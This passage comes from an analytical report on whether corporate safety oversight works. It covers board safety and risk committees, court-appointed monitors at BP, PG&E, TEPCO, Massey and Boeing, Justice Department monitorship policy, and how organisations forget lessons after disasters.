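A court ruling allowed a cleaner test of a related question. In January 2009, the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Gantler v. Stephens* that executives who do not sit on the board owe shareholders the same legal duties as directors. This made it easier for shareholders to sue a compliance or finance chief for failing to control safety risks. The test was cleaner because the ruling applied only to companies incorporated in Delaware and was unrelated to their safety records.

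*Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) compared workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces in the same industries owned by companies incorporated elsewhere. Injury rates in the two groups followed the same trend in the three years before the ruling, which makes it more believable that they would have continued to do so without it. In the two years after the ruling, injuries at the Delaware companies fell by about 8 to 11 percent relative to the others.

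The ruling came during a financial crisis, which could have affected the two groups differently. The researchers checked profits, share returns and hiring, and found no significant difference between the groups in how these had changed. But two years is too short a period to show whether executives stayed as careful once the ruling was no longer news.

The fall was larger at companies that already had a company-wide system for managing risk, and smaller at companies that were short of money. Fear of a lawsuit apparently helped most when executives had both a working system and a budget. The fall was also larger where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board, because the ruling had newly exposed those executives to lawsuits.

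### Women directors and committee power

Yoonseock Son, Kaitlin Wowak and Corinne Post studied 266 American companies from 2002 to 2011, a total of 1,442 firm-years. They found fewer accidents and injuries at companies with more women on the board (Roddel, 2025, *Corporate boards with more women in positions of power lead to safer workplaces*). The link was much stronger when the women held powerful positions on important board committees. The researchers found the same pattern for directors from racial and ethnic minorities.

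The finding about committees is more useful here because it suggests that a director's influence matters as well as her presence. The researchers think that directors with power speak up more and have more success with their ideas. Wowak and Son also suggest that boards with more women ask managers for safety reports, which is plausible, but the study did not observe what happened in boardrooms. The companies also chose for themselves whether to appoint women, so those that promote women to important committees may be better managed in other ways that also prevent injuries.

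Directors can also be independent on paper and still owe their seats to the chief executive. Researchers call a board "co-opted" to the extent that its members joined after the current chief executive took office. Joo, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to safety in *Board Co-Option and Workplace Safety*. It is a sensible refinement, because a count of independent directors does not distinguish between those the chief executive recruited and those who helped to appoint the chief executive.

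### Committees and pay in Australia

Bentley, Farr-Warton and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders*, studied board committees directly, using data on Australia's 200 largest listed companies from 2009 to 2021. They recorded whether each board had a corporate social responsibility committee, which typically covers much more than safety, and whether executives' pay depended partly on environmental, social and governance (ESG) results.

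Companies with a committee scored about ten points higher on a 100-point index of commitment to safety, based on their policies, safety teams, training and certification. Across 680 firm-years, they also reported 0.68 fewer lost-time injuries per million working hours, counting injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. When the researchers controlled for the commitment index, the difference shrank to 0.44 and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that committees reduce injuries by strengthening commitment, but the figures would look the same if companies that already cared about safety tended to have both a committee and a high score.

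ESG-linked pay had a stronger link with injuries than committees did. Companies that used it reported about 1.1 fewer lost-time injuries per million hours, even after the researchers controlled for the index. In a smaller set of 262 firm-years, these companies also had fewer accidents per employee, while the committee made no detectable difference.

These numbers warrant caution, partly because the companies supplied the injury figures themselves and many did not report them every year. The analysis explained less than 9 percent of the variation in lost-time injuries. It also found lower injury rates in high-risk industries such as mining and construction than in other industries, although the report's text describes the opposite. Mines are unlikely to be safer than offices, so the figures may partly reflect how carefully companies count injuries. In the accident data, companies with more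 women on their boards had slightly more accidents per employee, the reverse of the American finding. Bentley and colleagues point out that an organisation with an improving safety culture may report more accidents.

The study also recorded only whether a committee existed, so it would have counted Massey's in 2009, when that committee was not yet collecting compliance data. If some committees work and others have become a formality, the average effect will understate what a good one can do. Findings about broad committees may also not apply to specialised ones. Ebbevi and colleagues cite a study in which committees with specific goals achieved better results than general sustainability committees.

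### When the accident comes before the committee

Comparisons of companies with and without safety committees also face the problem of reverse causation, because accidents can lead companies to create or change these committees. Massey and Boeing created theirs after fatal accidents, and BP reconstituted its own after Texas City. A researcher who checked the accident records of companies with safety committees would therefore find many deaths, and might wrongly conclude that the committees had made accidents more likely.

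Counting only the accidents that happen after a committee starts work only partly solves the problem. A company that has just had a disaster may still be more hazardous than average, so its committee could look ineffective even if it was preventing accidents. Selection can also make a committee look better than it is, because companies that are already cautious may be more likely to create one, and it then gets credit for their existing habits.

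A law that requires every company above a certain size to have a board committee can help researchers separate the committee's effect from the company's history, because size determines which companies have one, rather than past accidents or good management. Nobody has yet used such a law to study board safety committees, but researchers have done so with banks.

### Risk committees at banks

A bank's board risk committee monitors how much the bank could lose on its loans and investments, and checks whether managers are measuring those risks properly. Banks are well suited to statistical study because they file detailed accounts every quarter and their share prices respond to their risks every day.

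In *Stronger Risk Controls Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli studied the work of the managers whom such a committee oversees. They used hand-collected data on the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies to score the strength and independence of each one's risk management. Those with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the private mortgage-backed securities that lost much of their value in the financial crisis. In the version published in 2013, they also found that high-scoring companies had fewer bad loans and that their most extreme share-price falls were smaller.

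This is encouraging evidence for strong internal controls but weaker evidence about directors, because the score covers the whole risk management function. Selection is also a concern, because a bank whose leaders disliked risk would probably have hired a powerful risk officer and avoided the securities anyway.

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Stulz (2021) noted in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that most of the banks the act covered already had one. In the finished study of the same name, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) compared banks that had chosen to create a committee with banks that created one only when the law required it.

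In 2006, 24 of the 61 large banks in the sample had a risk committee. During the crisis, in 2007 and 2008, those banks did no better than the others on share price volatility, extreme losses or bad loans. This first comparison used only 77 observations, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

The researchers then followed large banks from 2003 to 2018, using difference-in-differences. Their results depended on when and why a bank had created its committee:

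- Banks that created a committee in 2010 or later, when the law required one, showed no fall in any measure of risk.
- Banks that had created one earlier had smaller losses on their worst trading days, but their share prices became more volatile overall.
- Among the early adopters, banks with more expertise on the committee had fewer bad loans and earned better returns for the risk they took.

At early adopters, raising the share of experts on the committee from none to half was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25 percent of assets, which is half the 2006 average of 0.5 percent for banks with a committee. The definition of an expert was loose and included anyone with an MBA. At banks that the law had forced to act, more expertise was associated with larger loan losses, but also with higher profits.

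A 2024 study by Balasubramanyan and co-authors, described by Stulz and colleagues, used a different method and also found no reduction in risk from required committees. It compared banks just above the law's threshold of $10 billion in assets with banks just below it, which should be similar except that the law doesn't apply to them. This is strong evidence about banks of roughly that size, but much weaker evidence about the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage.

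### What the bank results mean for safety committees

Directors who never wanted a committee might make sure it changes nothing, but Stulz and colleagues prefer a less pessimistic explanation, that some banks need a risk committee less than others. A simple lender can judge its risks from ordinary accounts, which the audit committee already checks, whereas a bank that trades complex securities needs directors who can question the models its managers use. Before the law, large and complex banks and those with less capital to absorb losses were more likely to have a risk committee, so the law mostly added committees at banks that had less use for them.

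The evidence fits both readings and doesn't rule out a third. The early adopters chose when to create their committees, and some may have done so as part of a wider effort to control risk. If so, part of the improvement would have happened without the committee.

Stulz and colleagues also argue that a good risk committee need not reduce risk. Banks make money by taking risks, and directors who trust their risk figures may reasonably decide to take more. An earlier version of the paper, by Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), found no reduction in risk on average and presented this as consistent with their theory. The argument applies less well to a refinery. Postponing pipe inspections saves money, but no sensible board would accept a higher chance of an explosion because it had better data on corrosion. A study that finds no fall in risk is therefore stronger evidence against a safety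 committee than against a bank's risk committee.

Bank research has a problem similar to the one with injury data. Stulz and colleagues measured extreme losses using the worst 5 percent of trading days, about 13 days a year. This measure can miss the risk of collapse, because a bank's bad days can be mild for a decade before it fails.

The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees at financial companies, 14 of them banks, for an average of more than two hours each. The chairs described frequent direct contact with the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of measuring and controlling risk, and none said that the chief executive had obstructed it. Stulz and colleagues concluded that the committees actively monitor management instead of just approving its proposals. They may be right, but the chairs were describing their own work, as Murphy's committee members had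 been. When asked how often the committee disagreed with management over risk policy, the chairs gave an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. This low average could mean that managers settle problems with the committee early, or that the committee rarely challenges them.

The chairs also said their committees spent about half their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for the next inspection and responding to the last one. Regulators read the committees' minutes, which makes it hard for a committee to do nothing. But the required work leaves directors less time to look for dangers the regulators have not thought of.

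## Why some reforms lasted and others decayed

No statistical study has shown which features make a board safety committee or an independent monitor last, so the best clues come from comparing the six cases. The table lists the nine main oversight bodies in those cases. A serious failure here means a fatal accident of the kind the body was supposed to prevent, or a breakdown that could have led to a disaster.

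| Reform | Who imposed it | Years in force | Mandate | Technical expertise | Who could stop operations | Evidence of function | Serious failure within the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | The utilities | 1979 to now | All US commercial nuclear plants | Nuclear specialists and peers from other plants | NRC | Yes | Davis-Besse, 2002 |
| BP's board safety committee | BP's board | 2006 to now, renamed | Safety across the company | Little in 2010, more by 2016 | BP | Unclear | Macondo, 2010; Toledo, 2022 |
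| BP's refinery monitor | BP's board, on the Baker Panel's advice | 2007 to at least 2012 | Five US refineries | Retired oil executive | BP | Unclear | Fatal accident at Texas City, 2008 |
| BP's drilling monitor | Federal court | Four years, after the 2013 plea | Deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico | Process safety | BP, though the EPA could bar it from federal contracts | Unclear | None |
| Massey's board safety committee | State court | 2008 to 2011 | Mine safety and the environment | Former coal executives | MSHA, one part of a mine at a time | No | Upper Big Branch, 2010 |
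| PG&E's court-appointed monitor | Federal court | 2017 to 2022 | Gas and ethics, later wildfires | Lawyers, with outside safety experts | The judge, through the probation terms | Yes | Zogg Fire, 2020; Dixie Fire, 2021 |
| PG&E's state monitor | CPUC | 2022 to 2027 | Gas and electricity | Energy consultants | CPUC | Some | None recorded from 2023 to 2025 |
| TEPCO's monitoring committee | TEPCO | 2012 to 2026 | Nuclear reform | Former US nuclear regulator as chair | Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority | Yes in 2015, little later | Security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2020 |
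| Boeing's board safety committee | Boeing's board | 2019 to now | Design, manufacturing, maintenance and delivery | Retired admiral as first chair | FAA | Partial | Door plug, 2024 |

### Counting the results

Four of the nine bodies still exist: INPO, the board committees at BP and Boeing, and PG&E's state monitor. Three others were monitors who finished their terms. TEPCO's board disbanded its committee after 14 years, and Massey's lapsed in a merger about two years before it was due to end. No other body ended early, so survival is very weak evidence of which bodies worked.

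There is clear evidence that four of the bodies worked, because somebody changed a decision after hearing from them. INPO persuaded some utilities to shut plants down. PG&E's court-appointed monitor got the company to send tree crews to its riskiest lines, and the state monitor got it to bring forward a few overdue repairs. TEPCO adopted a new disclosure policy in 2015 on its committee's recommendation. Boeing's directors heard plenty of bad news, but outsiders can't tell what they changed because of it. The public record on BP's three bodies is too thin to judge whether they worked, and Massey's committee seems never to have worked.

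A serious failure occurred within the mandates of seven of the nine bodies, including three of the four that functioned. A body could learn bad news, change some decisions and still miss the next failure. But the count depends heavily on how a serious failure is defined. If only accidents that killed ten or more people counted, it would drop from seven to two, the Macondo blowout and the Upper Big Branch explosion. The Camp Fire killed far more people than either, but it isn't counted because PG&E's monitor had no mandate over wildfires when the fire started.

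None of these counts is a failure rate for safety reforms in general, because companies that have a second disaster attract more study than those that avoid one. Five of the nine bodies belonged to BP or PG&E, so their results are not independent. Some bodies also had far more opportunity to fail than others. INPO has watched about 100 reactors for 47 years, while Massey's committee watched one company for three years. The cases are more useful for testing explanations than for estimating a rate, because one clear exception can show that a feature was not enough by itself to make a reform last.

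### Director expertise

Expert directors were not enough at Massey. Two members of its committee knew mining well, but the committee did not begin gathering compliance data until after 29 miners had died.

Expertise mostly helped directors ask better questions. When an engineer and a lawyer on the same committee read the same papers, the engineer is more likely to notice a missing figure, such as the number of kicks in BP's drilling reports. Someone then has to obtain that figure, but few directors have the time, and managers control most of the data.

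TEPCO and PG&E show how much outside oversight depends on access. TEPCO's committee was led by a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but it relied heavily on the company's self-assessments and missed the unrepaired intrusion detectors. PG&E's monitor, the lawyer Mark Filip, sent people to inspect the trees. KQED reported that they found missed trees and a record-keeping system full of errors. Filip's team suggested that PG&E consider withholding contractors' pay until they had fully recorded their work, according to Courthouse News.

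Filip's team used outside specialists for this work. Its final report, attached to *Prepared Testimony of Thomas Long and Sylvie Ashford* (2024), describes them as among the best in their fields. Using such specialists seems to be unusual. In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law professor Veronica Root Martinez writes that most monitors are lawyers and former prosecutors, even where the company's failure was one of engineering or finance. She recommends teams that combine legal, technical and organisational knowledge. The PG&E case supports her recommendation, since a lawyer working alone could not have calculated how long a section of pipe would last.

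INPO's inspectors have expertise and access, but they missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. In the bank studies, more expertise on a risk committee was associated with fewer bad loans only at banks that had created the committee by choice. Experts probably help most where managers already want their advice.

### The monitor's mandate

Three of the monitors oversaw the part of the company where the last accident had happened. BP's refinery monitor had no authority over drilling, its drilling monitor had none over refineries, and PG&E's monitor began with gas pipelines. Both companies had a disaster outside a monitor's mandate during that monitor's term. The Macondo blowout happened while BP's refinery monitor was serving, and PG&E's power lines started deadly wildfires in its monitor's first two years. The later fire at BP's Toledo refinery came several years after the drilling monitor had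 left.

This gap recurs for understandable reasons. After an accident, investigators have the most evidence about the operation that failed, and a court's authority usually rests on the offence before it. The company also has good reason to argue for a narrow, cheaper mandate. US policy now encourages narrow mandates. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) told federal prosecutors to tailor a monitor's work to the "specific issues and concerns that created the need for the monitor". That is a sensible way to limit costs after a bribery case, but at a company with refineries, pipelines and oil rigs, the next accident is then likely to happen in an operation the monitor does not cover.

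A monitor can also find problems outside the original mandate. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) describes the monitor that prosecutors required at the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb in 2005 after a securities fraud case. He uncovered unrelated violations of competition law, and the chief executive lost his job. Companies object to this as "scope creep", and it does make a monitor's cost and reach harder to predict.

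Boeing's board committee was responsible for manufacturing when workers left out the door plug's bolts, so a broad remit was not enough. A committee also needs access to the work and someone to report to. Bristol-Myers Squibb's monitor could require the company to take any step he thought necessary to comply with its agreement. He reported to the Justice Department every quarter, and senior managers could read his reports only after the department had reviewed them. TEPCO's president, by contrast, approved the company's self-assessment before the monitoring committee saw the results. Massey's committee lost its best source of information before it started, because the safety vice president reported to the chief executive.

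Whom a monitor reported to mattered more than whether it published its findings. INPO keeps its findings secret and has still persuaded utilities to act, while TEPCO's committee published its opinions and overlooked the decay at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. But publication lets other people use what a monitor finds, as California's consumer advocates did with a report on PG&E. Gallo and colleagues note that most monitors' reports are never published, or are published only with heavy redactions.

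In an interview for Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023), Root Martinez listed the usual reasons for keeping monitors' reports confidential. The reports may contain trade secrets, employees may stop trusting the monitor, and the government is supposed to look after the public's interest. Companies also fear lawsuits, although they seldom say so. She proposes publishing a short report at the end of each monitorship but keeping the detailed reports confidential, because monitors might otherwise stop writing things down. Volkswagen's monitor published reports after the company's diesel emissions fraud because its criminal settlement required it. A report at the end would help the public judge a monitor but would come too late for anyone living near a dangerous plant.

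A fixed term suits some tasks better than others. PG&E could finish testing 500 miles of pipeline within its probation, but Filip noted in his final report that several of the court's 15 technical requirements were continuing practices that a company never completes. A longer term does not fully solve the problem. TEPCO's committee lasted 14 years but met much less often than planned.

### What happens when a monitor leaves

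The best evidence on whether monitors have lasting effects comes from Gallo and colleagues. They studied 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that listed companies made with the Justice Department between 2001 and 2019. In these agreements, prosecutors hold off on prosecuting a company that accepts penalties and promises reforms. Fifty-nine of the agreements required a monitor. The researchers compared violations at companies with and without monitors before, during and after the monitor's term.

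While the monitor was present, companies committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than similar companies without one. The average company had 46 violations over the whole study period, so this was an estimated reduction of 8 to 12 violations. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

Companies that were given a monitor had usually done something worse, which could have distorted the comparison. But the two groups had similar records of violations beforehand, and the result held when the researchers matched companies on the terms of their agreements and other features. Whether a company got a monitor also depended partly on which administration was in office. Regulators might have scrutinized companies less once they had a monitor, but the researchers found no drop in inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency.

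The study is weaker evidence about disasters. It counted everything from accounting offences to pollution, and a company might commit fewer minor offences without becoming less likely to have an explosion. Of the 59 monitors, 27 came from foreign bribery cases, and the study left out monitors appointed after a conviction, such as those at PG&E and BP.

The researchers also tried to find out why the improvement faded. They used computer analysis of executives' unscripted answers on calls with investors to measure how much importance each company gave to ethics and compliance. The scores rose while the monitor was there and fell afterward. This measure is indirect, since executives may just talk more about compliance while a monitor is present. The changes lasted longer where the monitor had done similar work before or stayed longer, which is an argument against short terms and inexperienced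 monitors.

Monitors are expensive too. Gallo and colleagues estimated that a monitor directly costs a company about 2 percent of its net income. They also found a lasting fall in innovation, measured partly by patents, and suggested that this may help explain why managers lose interest in the reforms.

### Repeat offenders

Some companies get into trouble again despite having a monitor. *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships*, by Todd Haugh and Hui Chen on CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes how Zimmer, which makes artificial joints, received one monitor after a case about paying kickbacks to doctors, another a few years later for bribing foreign officials, and a third after breaking the agreement that settled the bribery case. The first monitor was the firm of John Ashcroft, a former US attorney general. A prosecutor who had worked under Ashcroft chose the firm without competitive bidding, and it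 billed $7.5 million in the first five months.

Boeing had also been under a government-imposed monitor before, according to Ford and Hess (2009). Massey had already pleaded guilty over the Aracoma fire when prosecutors settled the Upper Big Branch case without charging the company. The settlement provided $209 million for safety improvements, fines and restitution, according to the Systemic Justice Project's *Deferred and Non-Prosecution Agreements*.

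*Soft on Corporate Crime*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, cites repeat offenders as evidence that letting companies avoid prosecution through agreements does not prevent further crime. Most of the companies that had repeatedly faced enforcement and avoided prosecution were large multinationals. But a company with 100,000 employees has more chances to break the law than a small one, so these cases need a comparison group. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of corporate prosecutions, compares companies that settled without a conviction with companies that pleaded guilty. Those that avoided a conviction were less likely to be punished by the Justice Department for further crimes, but they had more regulatory violations.

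Haugh and Chen think the deeper problem is that nobody has defined a successful monitorship. They want monitors to measure employees' behaviour at the start and end, and to earn more if it improves. They also propose a federal office to set standards and keep what monitors learn. Paying for results would work better for bribery training than for preventing explosions, which are too rare to show improvement over a few years. Process safety monitors would have to be paid based on leading indicators such as overdue inspections, but companies can meet an indicator without reducing the risk, as PG&E's mileage targets showed.

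### The Justice Department's policy since 2025

The Justice Department has become more reluctant to require monitors. Galeotti, who then led its Criminal Division, told prosecutors in May 2025 to consider four things:

- how serious another offence would be for US interests
- whether a regulator already provides enough oversight
- how good the company's compliance programme and culture are by the time of the settlement
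- whether the company can test and update that programme itself

If prosecutors still want a monitor, the company proposes three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview them and can ask for others. The company promises not to hire the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. The company pays the monitor, but the department caps hourly rates and must approve the budget. The cap addresses the complaint about Zimmer's bills. The selection process still gives a company that has broken the law considerable influence over who will check it.

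The department also reviewed existing monitorships. It had already ended the one at the mining and trading company Glencore in March 2025, more than a year early, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. In March 2026, a new department-wide policy ruled out monitors for companies that report their own misconduct and cooperate fully, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

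But the decline began earlier. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) reports the share of publicly reported settlements and decisions not to prosecute that required either a monitor or self-reporting by the company. That share was between 59 and 73 percent from 2019 to 2021, then fell to 25 percent in 2022 and 23 percent in 2023. It rose to 52 percent in 2024 and was 39 percent in 2025. These figures combine monitors with self-reporting, which is a much weaker check.

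Boeing's case shows the change most clearly. The rejected 2024 plea deal would have invited public applications for the monitor's job, which Haugh and Chen considered a step forward. Instead of a monitor, the 2025 agreement gave Boeing what Judge O'Connor called "a consultant of its own choosing", according to The Texas Lawbook.

### Regulatory pressure

Galeotti assumes in the memo that a capable regulator can make a monitor unnecessary, and the cases partly support this. The quickest changes came after an authority limited what a company could do until it improved. In each case, delay had started to cost the company more than the repairs did. Five months after Japan's regulator stopped Kashiwazaki-Kariwa from moving nuclear fuel, the plant was restoring every failed detector within a day. Boeing had collected figures on defects and unfinished work for its own purposes, but it began using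 them to control risk after the FAA capped production. PG&E could not pay dividends until its tree work complied with the law.

The authorities that succeeded set a condition for restarting or growing and sent people to check that it was met. Having the power to stop work was not enough. In 2009 MSHA ordered miners out of parts of Upper Big Branch 48 times, and the mine still exploded the following spring. Each order dealt with a particular violation, and none made the whole mine's continued operation depend on better ventilation. The NRC drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse but then let it run for several more weeks. The FAA could have limited Boeing's production before the door plug blew out, but its inspectors had not recognised the problem.

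Some operations are also too important to stop. Closing one reactor costs its owner a great deal, but other power stations can replace its electricity. Nobody could shut down PG&E, and even brief local shutoffs were unpopular, although they clearly worked. After the 2019 windstorms, PG&E photographed hundreds of fallen trees and limbs on lines it had switched off, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But the public pressed PG&E to keep the power on while the judge pressed it to prevent fires, and the company relaxed its shutoff criteria.

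After supervising PG&E for years, Judge Alsup and Filip both concluded that more of the same supervision would not be enough. Alsup came to believe that the company should be split into at least two utilities, one of them for the areas most prone to fire. Filip suggested that California consider regulatory changes or new approaches, according to Claims Journal.

The cases differ in what happened once the pressure ended. BP's fatal fire at Toledo came three and a half years after its agreement with the EPA expired, which fits the decline that Gallo and colleagues found. PG&E, however, had fewer fires after its probation than during it, though the state was still overseeing the company. The state's regulator had ordered PG&E in 2018 to carry out consultants' recommendations on safety culture, and in 2023 it required a plan for tracking 13 of them, including some that were still incomplete,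 according to a filing by PG&E.

The type of reform probably mattered as well. PG&E's biggest improvement came from equipment settings that cut the power when something touches a line, which work whether or not managers are thinking about safety. Tree inspection depends on thousands of people doing careful work every year, and it gets worse when their supervisors lose interest. A company can still loosen the settings, as PG&E did with its shutoff criteria, but that takes a deliberate decision.

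The NRC has regulated American utilities for as long as INPO has existed, so INPO's long survival is weak evidence that peer inspection would last without a regulator behind it. Boeing is also still under the FAA's limit.

### Powerful chief executives, money, old equipment and chance

Massey's dominant chief executive, Blankenship, explains what happened there better than the design of its committee does, because the directors did not challenge him until after the disaster. That explanation does not fit PG&E, which had five chief executives during its monitorship. Filip, the monitor, thought this constant turnover was part of the company's trouble. But turnover does not explain much either, because the gas business was the one that improved, even though it had six heads of operations in that period and the electric business had four, according to Filip's final report.

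Lack of money also partly explains why some reforms decayed. TEPCO was trying to save money when it cut its detector maintenance, and the study of executives' legal duties found that fear of lawsuits reduced injuries less at companies that were short of funds. But BP could afford to take over Amoco, and soon afterward it ordered its refineries to cut spending. PG&E more than tripled its yearly spending on tree management and still started the Dixie Fire. Managers at a rich company can still neglect safety, and a larger budget helps only if someone directs it at the main risk.

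Old equipment contributed to several of the failures. TEPCO's detectors were about 15 years old, a worn hook started the Camp Fire, and BP's pipes were corroding. But Boeing's airplane was three months old, and the coal dust at Upper Big Branch built up as miners worked. American reactors became more reliable as they aged. Old equipment needs more inspection and repair, so falling behind on that work is more dangerous, but age doesn't make failure inevitable.

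Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation. Suppose that a hazardous company has a serious failure once every 30 years on average, whatever its committee or monitor does. The probability of at least one failure during the years in the table would be about 10 percent at Massey, 15 percent under PG&E's court-appointed monitor, 21 percent at Boeing, 37 percent at TEPCO and 49 percent at BP. If the companies were independent, the probability that all five would have one would be about 1 in 1,800. That would be strong evidence against bad luck only if someone had picked the companies before knowing what happened to them.

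The investigations are better evidence against chance than the arithmetic. Luck probably decided when each accident happened and how many people it killed. At Davis-Besse, for example, a third of an inch of steel happened to hold. But the faults behind the accidents had usually existed for months or years, and people inside the companies knew about many of them. Miners had complained about the air at Upper Big Branch, guards at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa doubted that anyone could watch so many screens, and Boeing had rewritten its instruction on removing parts 11 times.

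## Whether safety oversight can be built before a catastrophe

Most of the utilities that joined INPO had never had a serious accident. But every other reform compared so far followed a disaster at the company that adopted it, which suggests that companies accept serious oversight only after people have died.

A disaster helps reformers in three ways. It makes directors pay attention to a danger they had neglected. It gives courts, regulators and shareholders the power to make the company change. It also lets investigators learn what failed. A company can get much of that knowledge from other people's accidents, but directors' attention is harder to sustain, and the power to force change usually has to come from outside the company.

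### How long the lessons last

Some of the best figures on how long a disaster holds people's attention come from coal mining. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) covers 20,864 American coal mines and 938 fatal incidents from 1983 to 2006. For two years after a fatal accident, the same mine was about 85 percent less likely to have another, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident lowered the risk of a fatal one by 7 percent, and only for a year.

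The 85 percent figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on few repeat accidents. Madsen put the average mine's risk at one fatal accident in 250 years. At that rate, 938 mines would have seven or eight more fatal accidents in the following two years, and an 85 percent reduction would leave about one. Mines that have had a fatal accident are probably larger or more dangerous than average, which would make both numbers higher, though still small.

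Madsen suspected that the lessons of a mine accident fade because workers leave. Annual turnover in the industry was 37 percent, so if every worker were equally likely to leave, only about 10 percent of those present at an accident would still be there five years later. Madsen could not confirm this explanation with the data.

A fatal accident at one mine also lowered the risk at other American mines by 2.5 to 3 percent. That is a small change for any one mine, but the sample had about 39 fatal incidents a year, so a 2.5 percent reduction would prevent about one a year, whereas an 85 percent reduction at a single average mine would prevent about one every 300 years. The effect on other mines grew stronger after three or four years, probably because regulation had tightened by then, so some of it came from leverage.

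Space launches fail much more often, which makes learning easier to measure. Madsen and Vinit Desai examined more than 4,600 launches, 426 of which failed, in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of failure depended on an organisation's earlier launches. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail than those with no failures on record.

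The model also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates continued, 56 percent of the lessons from a failure would remain after five years, and almost none from a success. "Learning" here means better results on later launches, since nobody tested what the engineers remembered.

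Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learned little from near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost foam insulation during launch but came home safely, and NASA barely investigated. The next year foam destroyed the shuttle Columbia.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argued that companies swing between caution and other goals. They followed 146 drug companies from 1997 to 2004. Of these, 48 had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug on safety grounds or adding a new boxed warning to its label. Those companies then applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles on clinical trials. Their caution later declined, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Staff turnover, new leaders,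 reorganisations and long periods without errors can all cause this decline.

Patents and trials are indirect measures of what managers care about. A regulator may demand more trials after a drug harms people, so the increase could reflect outside pressure more than a change in managers' priorities. The theory also came from NASA's two shuttle disasters, so those disasters can illustrate it but can't independently test it.

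### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. The joint had behaved unexpectedly before, and managers had come to treat this as an acceptable risk. A presidential commission led by William Rogers called NASA's safety system "silent". It recommended a safety office with enough staff, direct authority across the agency and a head who reported to NASA's administrator.

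NASA created the office that July but did not give it the direct authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). The human space flight centres kept their own safety staff, who reported to the centre directors. In 1990 Congress's auditors found that the centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. The board's *Report Volume I* (2003) noted that NASA never centralised the funding.

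The safety system then grew weaker. The shuttle programme's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade. In 1996 NASA began handing shuttle operations and much of the responsibility for safety to a single contractor. It replaced comprehensive inspection, which it called "oversight", with a more limited check it called "insight", and cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. In November 1996 an advisory panel that Congress had set up after a fatal fire in 1967 reviewed the contract and found no unacceptable risk.

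In 1999, after several close calls, a team reviewing the space shuttle warned that NASA managers were using past success to justify taking more risk and that safety staff were not independent enough. In September 2001, however, a senior NASA official testified that the shuttle's risk had fallen by more than a factor of five. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

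When foam struck Columbia during its launch in January 2003, engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers saw no need for them. The shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators concluded that schedule pressure and a silent safety programme "had returned to NASA".

Forgetting explains only part of this. NASA had never given the safety office the authority the Rogers Commission asked for, so some of the apparent decay was an unfinished reform, as at Massey. NASA had also received plenty of warnings since 1990, but it had no independent safety office that could stop a launch.

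NASA still has trouble with near misses. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule lost manoeuvrability while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station, but recovered and docked safely. NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its highest level, until February 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the agency should have treated it as a serious mishap from the start, and cited internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme (ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026)).

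### Refiners that learned from BP's explosion

Other oil companies could learn from the Texas City explosion without having one of their own. After the Baker Panel reported in January 2007, many of them voluntarily audited their process safety, and some also evaluated their safety culture, according to *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2008). Steve Arendt, a consultant who led the panel's assessment of BP's refineries, gave about 100 talks on the findings, including to more than 40 oil companies. He said process safety was now "on the radar screen of boards and chief executive officers". Arendt had a commercial interest in the subject because his firm sold advice on it, but he was also well placed to judge how companies had responded.

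Some lessons were specific enough to copy. The industry's main trade association soon set minimum distances between hazardous areas and portable buildings, such as the trailers at Texas City. It was less willing to give up blowdown drums, the kind of equipment that overflowed there, and argued that they could be reliable if companies designed and ran them properly. Its standards were not binding in either case.

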